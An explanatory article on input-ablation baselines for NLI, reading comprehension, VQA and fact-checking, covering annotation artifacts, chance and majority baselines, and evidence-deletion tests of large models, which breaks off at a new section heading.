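# Removing the evidence or removing the question: how to read input ablations of language understanding models

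## Evidence, query and what it means to remove one of them

Most tests of language understanding give a model some material and something to decide about it, such as a passage or photograph with a question, or a set of retrieved sentences with a claim to check. An input ablation removes one of these two parts to measure how well the model does without it. The method became a common check around 2018, when several research groups independently trained classifiers on just one part and found that many of them beat simple guessing.

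The *evidence* is the input that should settle the answer. The *query* is the input that says what to decide about the evidence. The task where researchers have studied the split most closely is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how they relate. If the premise makes the hypothesis true, the label is entailment; if it makes the hypothesis false, contradiction; if it does neither, neutral. The premise is the evidence and the hypothesis is the query. An invented item:

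- Premise: Two men are mending a net on the harbour wall.
- Hypothesis: Nobody is working at the harbour.
- Label: contradiction.

An experimenter can present this item in four ways.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | Both sentences | Whether both sentences can be true together |
| Evidence removed | "Nobody is working at the harbour." | The wording of the hypothesis, and general knowledge about harbours |
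| Query removed | "Two men are mending a net on the harbour wall." | Whatever the premise suggests about the hypothesis that might follow |
| Both removed | Only the names of the three labels | How often each label occurs |

The two middle rows look similar but leave the model in different positions. Without the premise, the model still has a definite statement to judge but lacks the grounds for judging it. A person in that position might say "I can't tell" or guess from experience. If the hypothesis is removed instead, there is no statement to judge. A model that still picks the correct label must be doing so because the evidence makes the query predictable, or because one label goes with that sort of evidence whatever the query.

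How the data were collected also matters. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, describe how crowd workers built SNLI, a large inference data set. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The same premise therefore appears with every label and can't indicate the right one by itself, but a hypothesis can reveal its label because the worker wrote it with that label in mind.

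### Two ways to run the test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the classic procedure. The experimenter chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. The result is a partial-input baseline. Because the model trains only on reduced examples, it can learn whatever signal they contain and never learns to rely on the missing part.

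With large language models, experimenters often shorten the prompt instead of retraining. This takes less compute, but the instructions tend to change along with the input. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) prints two such prompts. In one, the model receives a claim and must give a verdict based "solely" on its internal knowledge. In the other, it also receives the evidence and must use both that and its internal knowledge. Both prompts allow only "support" or "refute", so the model has no way to decline.

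Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, allow a third verdict, "not enough info". They delete the sentences the model cited for its first verdict, ask again, and repeat for several rounds. In their view, a model that grounds its verdicts in the evidence should switch to "not enough info" as soon as the supporting sentences are gone. So a correct "support" without evidence counts as stored knowledge (facts the model learned in training) under the first design and as a failure under the second. The removal is much the same in both designs, but the permitted answers and the scoring rule determine what counts as a good result.

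### The same two roles in other tasks

The division carries over to other formats, with some strain towards the bottom of the table.

| Task | Evidence | Query | Output | Test without the evidence | Test without the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Hypothesis-only | Premise-only |
| Reading comprehension | Passage | Question | A span of the passage, a candidate answer or free text | Question-only | Passage-only |
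| Fact-checking | Retrieved sentences or documents | Claim | Support, refute or not enough info | Claim-only | Evidence-only |
| Visual question answering | Image | Question | A short answer | Question-only | Image-only |
| Multiple choice without a passage | None supplied; the model brings the facts | Question | One of the answer options | Already the normal condition | Choices-only |
| Scoring a solution with a reward model | The solution | The problem | A number | Problem-only | Solution-only |

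The upper rows can arguably be treated as one family. In the survey *Beyond Leaderboards*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) count reading comprehension as a kind of inference, since answering a question means finding an answer that the text entails. Researchers have also converted reading comprehension data into inference data and vice versa. Some image tasks are even closer to the harbour example. In NLVR2, the model receives two photographs and a statement, and decides whether the statement is true of them.

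The last row needs more explanation. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for the quality of the response, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, define it; developers use these scores to select training data and to steer other models. For mathematics problems, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, write the ideal score as the probability that the response y is correct given the problem x:

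r(x, y) = P(y is correct | x)

On this reading, the solution is the evidence being judged, and the problem is the query, which defines what the solution had to achieve. The match is only approximate, because a problem statement also contains facts. If it gives a train's speed as 80 km/h, a checker needs that number to verify the arithmetic. Removing the problem therefore removes both the query and some of the evidence.

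### A test carries the name of what it keeps

Researchers name these tests after the part of the input they keep. A hypothesis-only test removes the premise, which is the evidence, while a premise-only or passage-only test removes the hypothesis or question, which is the query. The conclusion depends on the part removed, so a reader who goes by the name alone can easily get it backwards.

The literature does little to clarify this distinction. In one sentence, Feng and colleagues give hypothesis-only models for inference, question-only models for images and paragraph-only models for reading comprehension as examples of partial-input baselines, although the paragraph-only models lack the query and the other two lack the evidence. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tried to clarify the terms by calling the premise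 the "context" and the hypothesis the "target". They write that the baseline uses only the target, but their table of accuracies labels the same baseline with the letter for context.

Confusing removal of the evidence with removal of the query can reverse a finding. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran both removals on bAbI, a set of twenty artificial reading tasks. On the second task, their model scored 17% with only the question, 86% with only the passage, and 100% with both. Someone who took "passage-only" to mean "without the passage" would conclude that the task hardly requires reading the story, when in fact the model needs the story and gains fairly little from the question.

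### Reading the score that remains

Residual accuracy is a model's accuracy after part of its input is removed. It means little unless we know what a model could score with no useful input, and there are two baselines for that score.

The *chance level* is the expected score of uniform random guessing: 1/k when every item has k options. Suppose a model scores 55% after a removal. With two options, chance is 50% and the model is 5 points above it. With five options, chance is 20% and the model is 35 points above it. A simple calculation makes the gap more concrete. Let the model know the answer to a share s of the items and guess blindly on the rest. Its accuracy a is then s + (1 − s)/k, which gives

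s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For a = 55%, this is 10% of the items when each has two options and about 44% when each has five. On a test of 100 items, blind guessing between two options has a standard error of 5 points, so 55% could easily be luck. With five options the standard error is 4 points, and 55% is almost nine standard errors above chance.

The formula is only a rough guide, because items do not divide cleanly into those a real model can answer and those it cannot. A model that can rule out two wrong options of the five and guesses among the other three will average 33% without being able to pick out the correct answer to any item.

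Chance accuracy is also harder to calculate when the number of options varies. Kaushik and Lipton give an average of 3.5 candidate answers per question for the news data set Who-did-What. If every question had close to that number, guessing would score about 29%. If half the questions had two candidates and half had five, the average would still be 3.5, but guessing would score 35%. When the model must mark a span in a passage, with no list of candidates, chance accuracy is close to zero.

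The second yardstick is the *most-frequent-label baseline*, also called the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label. This is the "both removed" row of the harbour example, and for a classifier it requires only a count of the labels. When labels are uneven, it is the stricter of the two yardsticks. If one of five labels covers 55% of the items, a residual accuracy of 55% does not show that the remaining input carries any signal.

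Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 85.27% on ADD-1, a two-label data set about adjectives and nouns, and 69.00% on SNLI, which has three labels. On ADD-1 the model had only learned to give the most common label every time, which is correct for 85.27% of the examples. The lower SNLI score is more informative because the most common label there covers only 34.28%. The baseline can also differ between parts of one data set. On SciTail, which draws on school science questions, they report 66.56% for both the development set and the test set, which is 16 points above the baseline for the development set and 6.5 points above the baseline for the test set.

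A score above both yardsticks shows that the remaining input carries information about the answer, but not what kind. One possibility is a *label cue*, which many papers call an annotation artifact: a feature that predicts the answer because of how people made the data. For example, crowd workers who have to write a false sentence may often use a negation. If 80 of every 100 hypotheses with the word "nobody" are contradictions, a model can label the harbour item correctly without knowing about the two men.

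A model may also use knowledge of the world. Poliak and colleagues are more lenient about this, allowing that it may count as part of understanding language, even if it is not in the spirit of the task. One SciTail hypothesis reads "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". A model may well have learned that this is true, but the correct label would still be neutral if the premise were about something else.

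*Reliance* is a property of a model, unlike a label cue, which is a property of data. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, treat reliance as the causal effect of one input on a given model's output. If a model would answer "contradiction" to the harbour hypothesis whatever the premise, its answer does not rely on the premise. Testing a classifier trained on hypotheses alone cannot show whether a classifier trained on pairs relies on the premise, because the two are different models.

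### Where the roles blur

Answer options act partly as query and partly as evidence. They narrow down what there is to decide, as a query does, but they also provide information about the answer, since one of them is correct. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has an item that illustrates both roles. The options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model without the question can pick the soda can because it is the only drink on the list. It can also use the fact that the other three do not degrade to guess that the question was about recycling, and answer that. In the second case, the model recovers much of the removed query from the options.

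In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on the school science test ARC from the answer options alone. Most ARC items have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

Removing the options and keeping the question tests something different from removing the question and keeping the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) uses it to test for memorised data. The prompt gives the question without any options but still asks for a letter. Because the letters stand for nothing, a model can beat the most-frequent-label baseline only if it has been trained on the item.

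A choices-only test also removes different things in different tasks. In the Story Cloze task, a model reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. The story is evidence and each ending works much like a hypothesis, so hiding the story removes evidence. Hiding a science question also leaves the model with only the options, so whether a test removes evidence or the query depends on what the hidden text does in the task.

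Defeasible inference is awkward in another way, because it adds a third sentence, the update, to a premise and a hypothesis that are neutral to each other. The model decides whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), the premise is that people are sitting around a rectangular table, the hypothesis is that they are having a work meeting, and the update that they are toddlers weakens the hypothesis.

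For this task, Srikanth and Rudinger treat the premise and hypothesis together as the context and the update as the target, and *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) makes the same division. Their partial-input baseline keeps only the update, so it hides the hypothesis, which a hypothesis-only test would keep.

An update-only test removes both the query and the background evidence, because the update functions as new evidence and the hypothesis is what it bears on. Its purpose is similar to that of the hypothesis-only test, since the update is the sentence that crowd workers wrote to fit a label and is therefore the most likely place for label cues. Srikanth and Rudinger's pair of terms follows this purpose, which suits a search for label cues. Function is the better guide to what a model could still have reasoned from.

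Removing the evidence or the query bears on two questions. One is whether a model can get the labels in a dataset right without that input, and by what route. The other is whether a particular model's output depends on that input when it is present. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a RoBERTa model (a language model from 2019) could ignore the context but mostly did not. Their conclusion may not hold when the query is removed instead, or for a model that has already learned half the answers.

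## Removing the evidence: label cues in hypotheses and questions

The classic evidence-removed test measures how well a classifier can predict a data set's labels from the query alone. In natural language inference, the experimenter deletes every premise, trains a new classifier from scratch on the hypotheses, and compares its score with the most-frequent-label baseline. A new classifier is needed because one trained on full pairs would have no training on hypotheses alone, so a poor score might only reflect the unfamiliar format.

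However, "from scratch" applies only to the inference task. Poliak and colleagues started from word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. Later experimenters started from BERT, a language model pretrained on Wikipedia and other text. The models therefore have some knowledge of the world before they see any hypotheses.

### Ten data sets without their premises

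Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten inference data sets, which they sorted by origin. For *elicited* data, a person wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. For *judged* data, people labelled pairs that already existed. For *recast* data, researchers converted, with little human work, material from another language task.

| Data set | Origin | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Most frequent label (%) | Gain (points) |
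|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 69.00 | 34.28 | 34.72 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Elicited | 55.52 | 35.45 | 20.07 |
| SciTail | Judged | 66.56 | 60.04 | 6.52 |
| JOCI | Judged | 62.61 | 57.26 | 5.35 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 85.27 | 85.27 | 0 |
| SICK | Judged | 56.87 | 56.87 | 0 |
| MPE | Judged | 42.40 | 42.40 | 0 |
| SPR | Recast | 86.57 | 65.44 | 21.13 |
| FN+ | Recast | 61.11 | 57.48 | 3.63 |
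| DPR | Recast | 49.95 | 49.95 | 0 |

The largest gain is on SNLI, where crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, but SPR shows that hypotheses can reveal the labels even when crowd workers didn't write them. Its hypotheses come from templates such as "X was sentient". The classifier correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the same statement about a campaign. This requires some knowledge of what the words mean, but no premise. The classifier scored 86.57% on SPR, while the best published score for a model with both inputs was 80.6%.

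FN+ has a cruder cue, which is bad grammar. Its makers replaced single words automatically, and many of the non-entailed hypotheses are ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations". In a sample that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

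Results that show no gain over the baseline need as much care as those that do. DPR tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and each hypothesis repeats the whole premise with the pronoun replaced by a possible referent, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". A person can reject that sentence without seeing the original. The hypothesis-only classifier scored no better than the baseline, but the best published model with both inputs scored only 49.5%. The lack of a gain may reflect the limits of 2018 models more than the absence of cues in the data. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a near-chance score does not show that a data set is free of cues, and the test cannot detect cues that appear only when both inputs are present.

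The lack of gain over the baseline on SICK and MPE probably does reflect weaker cues. In MPE, even the most label-specific words mostly appear with their label only 50 to 60% of the time. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that Tsuchiya found the same contrast in 2018, with a clear gain over the baseline on SNLI and none on SICK.

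### How a label gets into the wording

SNLI's premises are image captions. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, argue that the crowd workers found quick ways to write a hypothesis for each label. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the true hypothesis, the worker dropped detail and wrote that at least three people were on the dock. The worker added a motive missing from the caption for the neutral one, writing that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and used the word "not" in the false one.

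The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their sample caption was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers used "animals outdoors" for entailment, puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral, and pets "sitting on a couch" for contradiction. Vague nouns, purpose clauses and incompatible activities are all label cues in the finished data.

A simple statistic finds such words. For a word w and a label l, Poliak and colleagues compute the share of hypotheses containing w that carry the label:

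p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

With three equally common labels, an uninformative word has a value near 0.33 for each label. In their count on SNLI, "tall" has a value of 0.93 for neutral and "instrument" has 0.90 for entailment. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted word pairs in the SNLI training set. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. "Is sleeping" has a value of 0.86 for contradiction, since a sleeping person can't be doing what the caption describes. "A cat" has 0.85 for contradiction, probably because so many captions are about dogs.

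The hypothesis-only classifier gets its accuracy from many small cues rather than any single phrase. "Nobody is", for example, appears in only about 1% of the contradictions among SNLI's roughly 550,000 training pairs. Length is another cue. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have made some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

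The cues are also stronger for some labels than for others. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model had an average confidence of 0.84 on cue words for contradiction, such as "nobody" and "never", compared with 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues used a much simpler classifier than Poliak and colleagues, fastText, which uses only the words and word pairs in a text. It still labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly from the hypotheses. On MultiNLI's two test sets, where the most frequent label covers about 35% of examples, it labelled 53.9% and 52.3% correctly.

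They then called the items that fastText got right *easy* and the rest *hard*, and scored three full-input models on each group. The strongest, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's matched test set, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on label cues in the hypothesis.

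The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't measure how much DIIN relies on cues. A model that repeated fastText's answers would score zero on the hard items, because fastText got all of them wrong. DIIN scored 72.7%, so it was using other information, most plausibly the premise. The hard items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to cues, since unusual phrasings and wrong labels would tend to end up among them.

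Deleting the easy items is also a poor repair, as Gururangan and colleagues point out. If a researcher deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing each cue across the labels instead.

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the hypothesis predicts the label in this data set and in new items collected the same way. It doesn't identify the cue. Hypothesis-only models beat the baseline on both SPR and FN+, but they use word meaning on SPR and bad grammar on FN+. Elazar and colleagues stress that the score also doesn't show that a model trained on full pairs uses the cue.

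The literature is still unclear about this second limit. Román Jaimes trained the language model ELECTRA-Small twice on SNLI and got 61.6% from hypotheses alone and 89.4% from full pairs. He argues that any score between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, since a model could reach 60% by reasoning correctly about some pairs and guessing on the others. The hypothesis-only score is a sensible baseline for judging how much a data set requires of a model, but it doesn't show where another model's correct answers come from.

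A small gap between the two scores is also ambiguous. Writers who were trying to fool a model produced the data set in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). In the second round of collection, a RoBERTa model trained on this data scored 43.3% with both inputs and 42.6% with hypotheses alone. The hypotheses contained few cues to the label, and the full-input model had failed to learn much from the premises.

### Questions that predict their answers

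Visual question answering had the same problem before the inference studies appeared. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) trained a model on the questions from a popular data set, without the images. The model scored 48.21%, compared with 27.38% for always answering "yes" and 60.36% for the best model with images.

Some of the regularities are simple. "Tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is". For questions that begin "Do you see a", answering "yes" without seeing the image scores 87%. This is again because people wrote their questions while looking at the image, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one.

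Goyal and colleagues repaired the data by pairing images. They showed a worker a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and asked the worker to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Each pair gives the same question two different answers, so a model without the image must get one of them wrong. Evening out the answers across the whole data set would not have been enough, because the cue lies in the link between a type of question and its answer.

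The question-only model trained on the old data fell to 41.40% on the new data, and one trained on the new data reached 43.01%. The drop looks modest partly because pairing can't push the score to zero. A model that always gave one of a question's two correct answers would still be right about half the time. The pairing was also incomplete. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the new image had the same answer as the old one.

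Pairs also allow a more direct check on models that see the image. One such model, trained on the old data, answered both halves of a pair correctly in only 13.5% of cases. Training on the new data raised this to 17.7%. The share of pairs to which the model gave identical answers fell from 59.9% to 49.4%, so it still did not distinguish the two images in about half the pairs.

*AdaVQA* (2021) describes a second repair, VQA-CP, which redistributes the existing items, without adding images, so that each type of question has different common answers in training and in testing. The cue is still in the data, but a model that learned "tennis" from the training set loses points for relying on it.

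### Claims that predict their verdicts

The best-studied case in fact-checking is FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims alone. It scored 61.7%, compared with a baseline of 33.3%, and was only about 8 points behind the leading system that used evidence.

To find the cues, they ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information:

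LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

The logarithm is large when a phrase favours one label, and the factor p(w, l) keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. For refuted claims, "did not" ranked first, with p(l | w) = 0.83, followed by "yet to" with 0.90. FEVER's annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often with a negation.

A claim-only model might also rely on facts learned in pretraining. Schuster and colleagues tested this with an older network, because BERT had already been pretrained on Wikipedia. On claims alone, the network scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random vectors, which carry no prior knowledge. World knowledge therefore contributed about 3 points, and most of the rest came from the wording of the claims. That estimate applies to this network, and a model with more stored knowledge could gain far more.

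Schuster and colleagues built a small *symmetric* test set to fix this. For example, one original pair had the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence supporting it. They added a second claim, that he is American, and evidence supporting that. Each claim is now true given one piece of evidence and false given the other, so a claim-only model scores exactly 50%. They expanded 239 original pairs to 956 this way.

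Models trained on FEVER did badly on the new items from Schuster and colleagues. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and the leading evidence-based system's from 81.8% to 58.7%. Two people who checked a sample agreed with the labels in 94% of cases, which suggests the items were reasonable. Part of the drop could still come from odd-sounding new sentences and from false facts that contradict what BERT had learned. Even so, these results are better evidence about full-input models than the claim-only score, because they come from testing those models directly.

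Repairing the training was harder. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims in which a give-away phrase appears with an unexpected label. This raised BERT to 61.6% on the symmetric set but lowered its score on the original data by 1.6 points. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a larger gain, 9.8 points, from a *product of experts*, which trains a claim-only model alongside the main model and multiplies their predictions. The main model then learns less from items whose label can be predicted from the claim alone. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists the resulting score as 66.25%, still closer to guessing than to the 84.46% that the same model reached on the original data.

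A later data set, VitaminC, includes such pairs in its training data. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes each pair as two similarly worded pieces of evidence, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it.

A claim-only model can even beat a model given both inputs. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports this for the data sets MultiFC and Liar-Plus. The result is easy to misread, because the second text in those data sets isn't really evidence for or against the claim, so removing it doesn't lower accuracy. On FEVER, where the second text is evidence, the same kind of model scored 61.50% without it and 88.93% with it.

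In a similar case, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested claim-only and evidence-based models on four data sets in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*. On ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims about the climate, a claim-only model had the best accuracy, 61.8%, and adding retrieved evidence made large language models perform worse. The high claim-only score does suggest label cues, as they say, but the search program that supplied the evidence put under 7% of the relevant documents among its first five results, so the evidence was mostly irrelevant. On SciFact, where experts wrote the claims, the fine-tuned claim-only models stayed below 47% and the best evidence-based system reached 70.2%.

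### When a language model writes the hypotheses

Researchers increasingly use language models to write data that crowd workers used to write. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers received, collected hypotheses for some of its captions, and trained a hypothesis-only BERT on each set. They also checked a sample of the labels by hand.

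| Author of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Labels judged correct (%) | A cue for contradiction, with p(l \| w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72 | 92.7 | "sleeping", 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 83.7 | "bench", 0.87 |
| Llama-2 70B | 91 | 89.7 | "celebrity", 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 96 | 94.3 | "swimming", 0.92 |

GPT-4's labels were the most accurate and also the easiest to guess, so checking label quality, the usual safeguard, would have missed the problem. The models' writing was also far more repetitive than people's. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), a shorter version of the study, reports that "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. If a third of GPT-4's 133,629 training pairs are contradictions, that is more than one in five of them. Ten well-chosen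 words were enough for over 60% accuracy on each machine-written set, while ten words barely beat the baseline on SNLI.

The cues resemble those in human-written hypotheses. A BERT model trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI's own. Some cues came from the prompt. Its example of a neutral hypothesis contained "someone" and "catch", and both words became cues for the neutral label in Llama-2's output. All three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered. The numbers therefore don't apply to newer models or carefully filtered data, although the cause remains, because the writer still composes each hypothesis to fit a given label.

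Language models can also write the repair. Román Jaimes took SNLI items with strong cues, kept each hypothesis fixed and had GPT-5 mini change the premise just enough to change the label. In one item, a dog that jumps for a toy instead swims underwater for it. Two language models checked the results, and he discarded any item on which they disagreed. He scored models by *consistency*, the share of pairs in which both versions get the right label. A hypothesis-only model always scores zero because it gives both versions the same answer. Training on such pairs, mixed with ordinary SNLI items, raised ELECTRA-Small's consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The same pipeline produced the training and test pairs, so some of the gain may come from learning how GPT-5 mini edits.

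Some recent hypothesis-only tests skip the training, which changes what a low score means. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a data set about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only results for two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models. Their F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) were 77 to 88% with the premise and 21 to 29% without it. The scores without the premise are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, which *SEA-NLI* takes as a sign that the data are robust against simple cues.

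But a prompted model that has never trained on these hypotheses has had no chance to learn which cues go with which labels. It may also answer "neutral" to nearly everything, which is reasonable when there is no premise. If the labels are equally common and F1 is averaged over them, a model that always gives the same label scores about 17%, not far below the two Gemma models. To find out whether SEA-NLI has label cues, someone would have to train a classifier on its hypotheses.

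## Large models without the evidence: stored knowledge, refusals and invented images

Deng and colleagues use the FEVER claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" as an example. The claim-only classifiers of 2019 relied mostly on the wording of such claims. A large language model has more ways to reach the right verdict without the evidence. It may have stored knowledge about Queen, or it may have trained on this claim and its label, since FEVER is public. It may also pick up a label cue, such as the lack of a negation, or guess, which works half the time when the prompt allows only two verdicts.

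Residual accuracy combines the effects of stored knowledge, memorised labels and cues in the wording of claims. Stored knowledge helps with other claims about Queen but can be out of date. A memorised label doesn't help with a new claim, and a cue helps only with claims that people wrote in the same way. Rewording the claims should weaken memorised labels more than stored knowledge. Using a model trained before the test existed rules out memorised items.

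Refusals are a further complication. A classifier with three labels always outputs one of them, but a language model can reply that it can't tell, and most scoring counts that as an error. Residual accuracy is then a product:

residual accuracy = share of items answered × accuracy on the answered items

A model that answers everything and gets 40% right has the same score as one that answers half the items and gets 80% of those right. A model that always declines to answer scores zero, which looks like complete reliance on the evidence or a complete loss of ability, even if it could have answered most items correctly.

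### What a model should do without the evidence

How a model should respond when the evidence is missing depends on the query. If a user asks whether Queen is a British band, the model should answer from memory. If the user asks whether a document supports that claim and there is no document, the right verdict is "not enough info". A question about which fracture is visible in an X-ray has no right answer without the X-ray. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage* that a model that bases its answers on images should refuse in this case and ask for the missing image.

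Someone checking a benchmark for leaks wants the model to answer without the image, because refusals would hide how many questions can be answered from the text alone. For several of their benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues used prompts with the line "You MUST select exactly one answer", so a model that asked for the image would have disobeyed. A high score under such a prompt is good evidence that the questions can often be answered without the image, but it doesn't show how the model would react if a user forgot to attach one.

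### Removing the sentences a model cites

Deng and colleagues delete the sentences a model cites and ask it again, repeating this for four rounds. They use only claims originally labelled "support" or "refute", so every switch to "not enough info" lowers the model's accuracy against the original label.

If a model relies on the evidence, this accuracy should collapse after the first deletion. If a_r is the accuracy after r rounds of deletion and R is the last round, the three metrics are:

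Immediate Sensitivity: IS = 1 − a_1 / a_0

End-State Retention: ER = 1 − a_R / a_0

Ideal Offset: IO = 1 − (a_1 + … + a_R) / R

Higher is better for all three, despite the name of the second. IS measures how much of the initial accuracy disappears after one deletion, ER how much has disappeared by the end, and IO how low accuracy stays on average. IO doesn't divide by the starting accuracy, so it favours weak models. If two models never change a verdict, one that starts at 50% accuracy gets an IO of 50%, while one that starts at 95% gets 5%.

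The results on FEVER, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy with all sentences | IS | ER | IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18 | 10.75 | 11.02 | 14.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to switch (REAL) | 95.66 | 99.06 | 99.99 | 99.69 |

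Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence. That seems too strong, because three of the four models lost more than half of their accuracy after a single deletion, and the fourth, Llama, lost 44%.

Some of the verdicts that survived may also have been justified. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle a claim, but not every such sentence, and a document often states a fact twice. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that unannotated evidence may remain after a deletion. A model can also cite the wrong sentence, so that deleting the cited text leaves the right sentence in place. Llama's citations covered only 69% of the annotated evidence on FEVER.

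The later rounds help with this objection because repeated deletion gradually removes leftover evidence but leaves stored knowledge intact. On SciFact, whose claims come from research papers, Qwen kept 26% of its accuracy after one round and almost none after four, so what it kept after the first round seems to have come more from leftover evidence than from stored knowledge. On FEVER, Llama still had 32% of its accuracy after four rounds and GPT-4o-mini had 22%. Stored knowledge is a likelier explanation there, as the claims are about subjects with Wikipedia articles. Someone would have to read the remaining sentences to be sure.

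Measurements of Llama's internal state add a little support. As sentences were removed, that state moved towards the one Llama has when it judges the claim from general knowledge, with no document. On SciFact, the cosine similarity between the two directions of change rose from 0.427 to 0.456. The shift is small, and removing sentences already makes the input more like one with no document.

The training method, REAL, shows the model each claim twice. With the full set of sentences S, the target is the correct label l\* and its evidence E\*. With that evidence deleted, the target is "not enough info" (NEI) and no citation:

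L = −log P(l\*, E\* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S \ E\*)

Here c is the claim, and the second term penalises a model for keeping its verdict. Before the deletion, three other language models search for further supporting sentences to reduce the problem of unmarked evidence, and REAL adds to E\* the ones that most of them agree on. Training used only FEVER, but IS was also between 92% and 96% on three other data sets.

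The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning exaggerates the role of memory. Deng and colleagues left out claims whose original label was "not enough info", so the ordinarily fine-tuned model was trained to choose between only the other two labels. Its IS of 10.75% may reflect this training as much as stored knowledge.

REAL also lowered label accuracy on Climate-FEVER, to 74.86% from the ordinary model's 84.45%. But if a verdict counts only when the model also cites at least one correct sentence, REAL scores 68.69% and the ordinary model 61.85%, because the ordinary model labelled many more claims correctly without citing a correct sentence.

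### Answers about images that were never there

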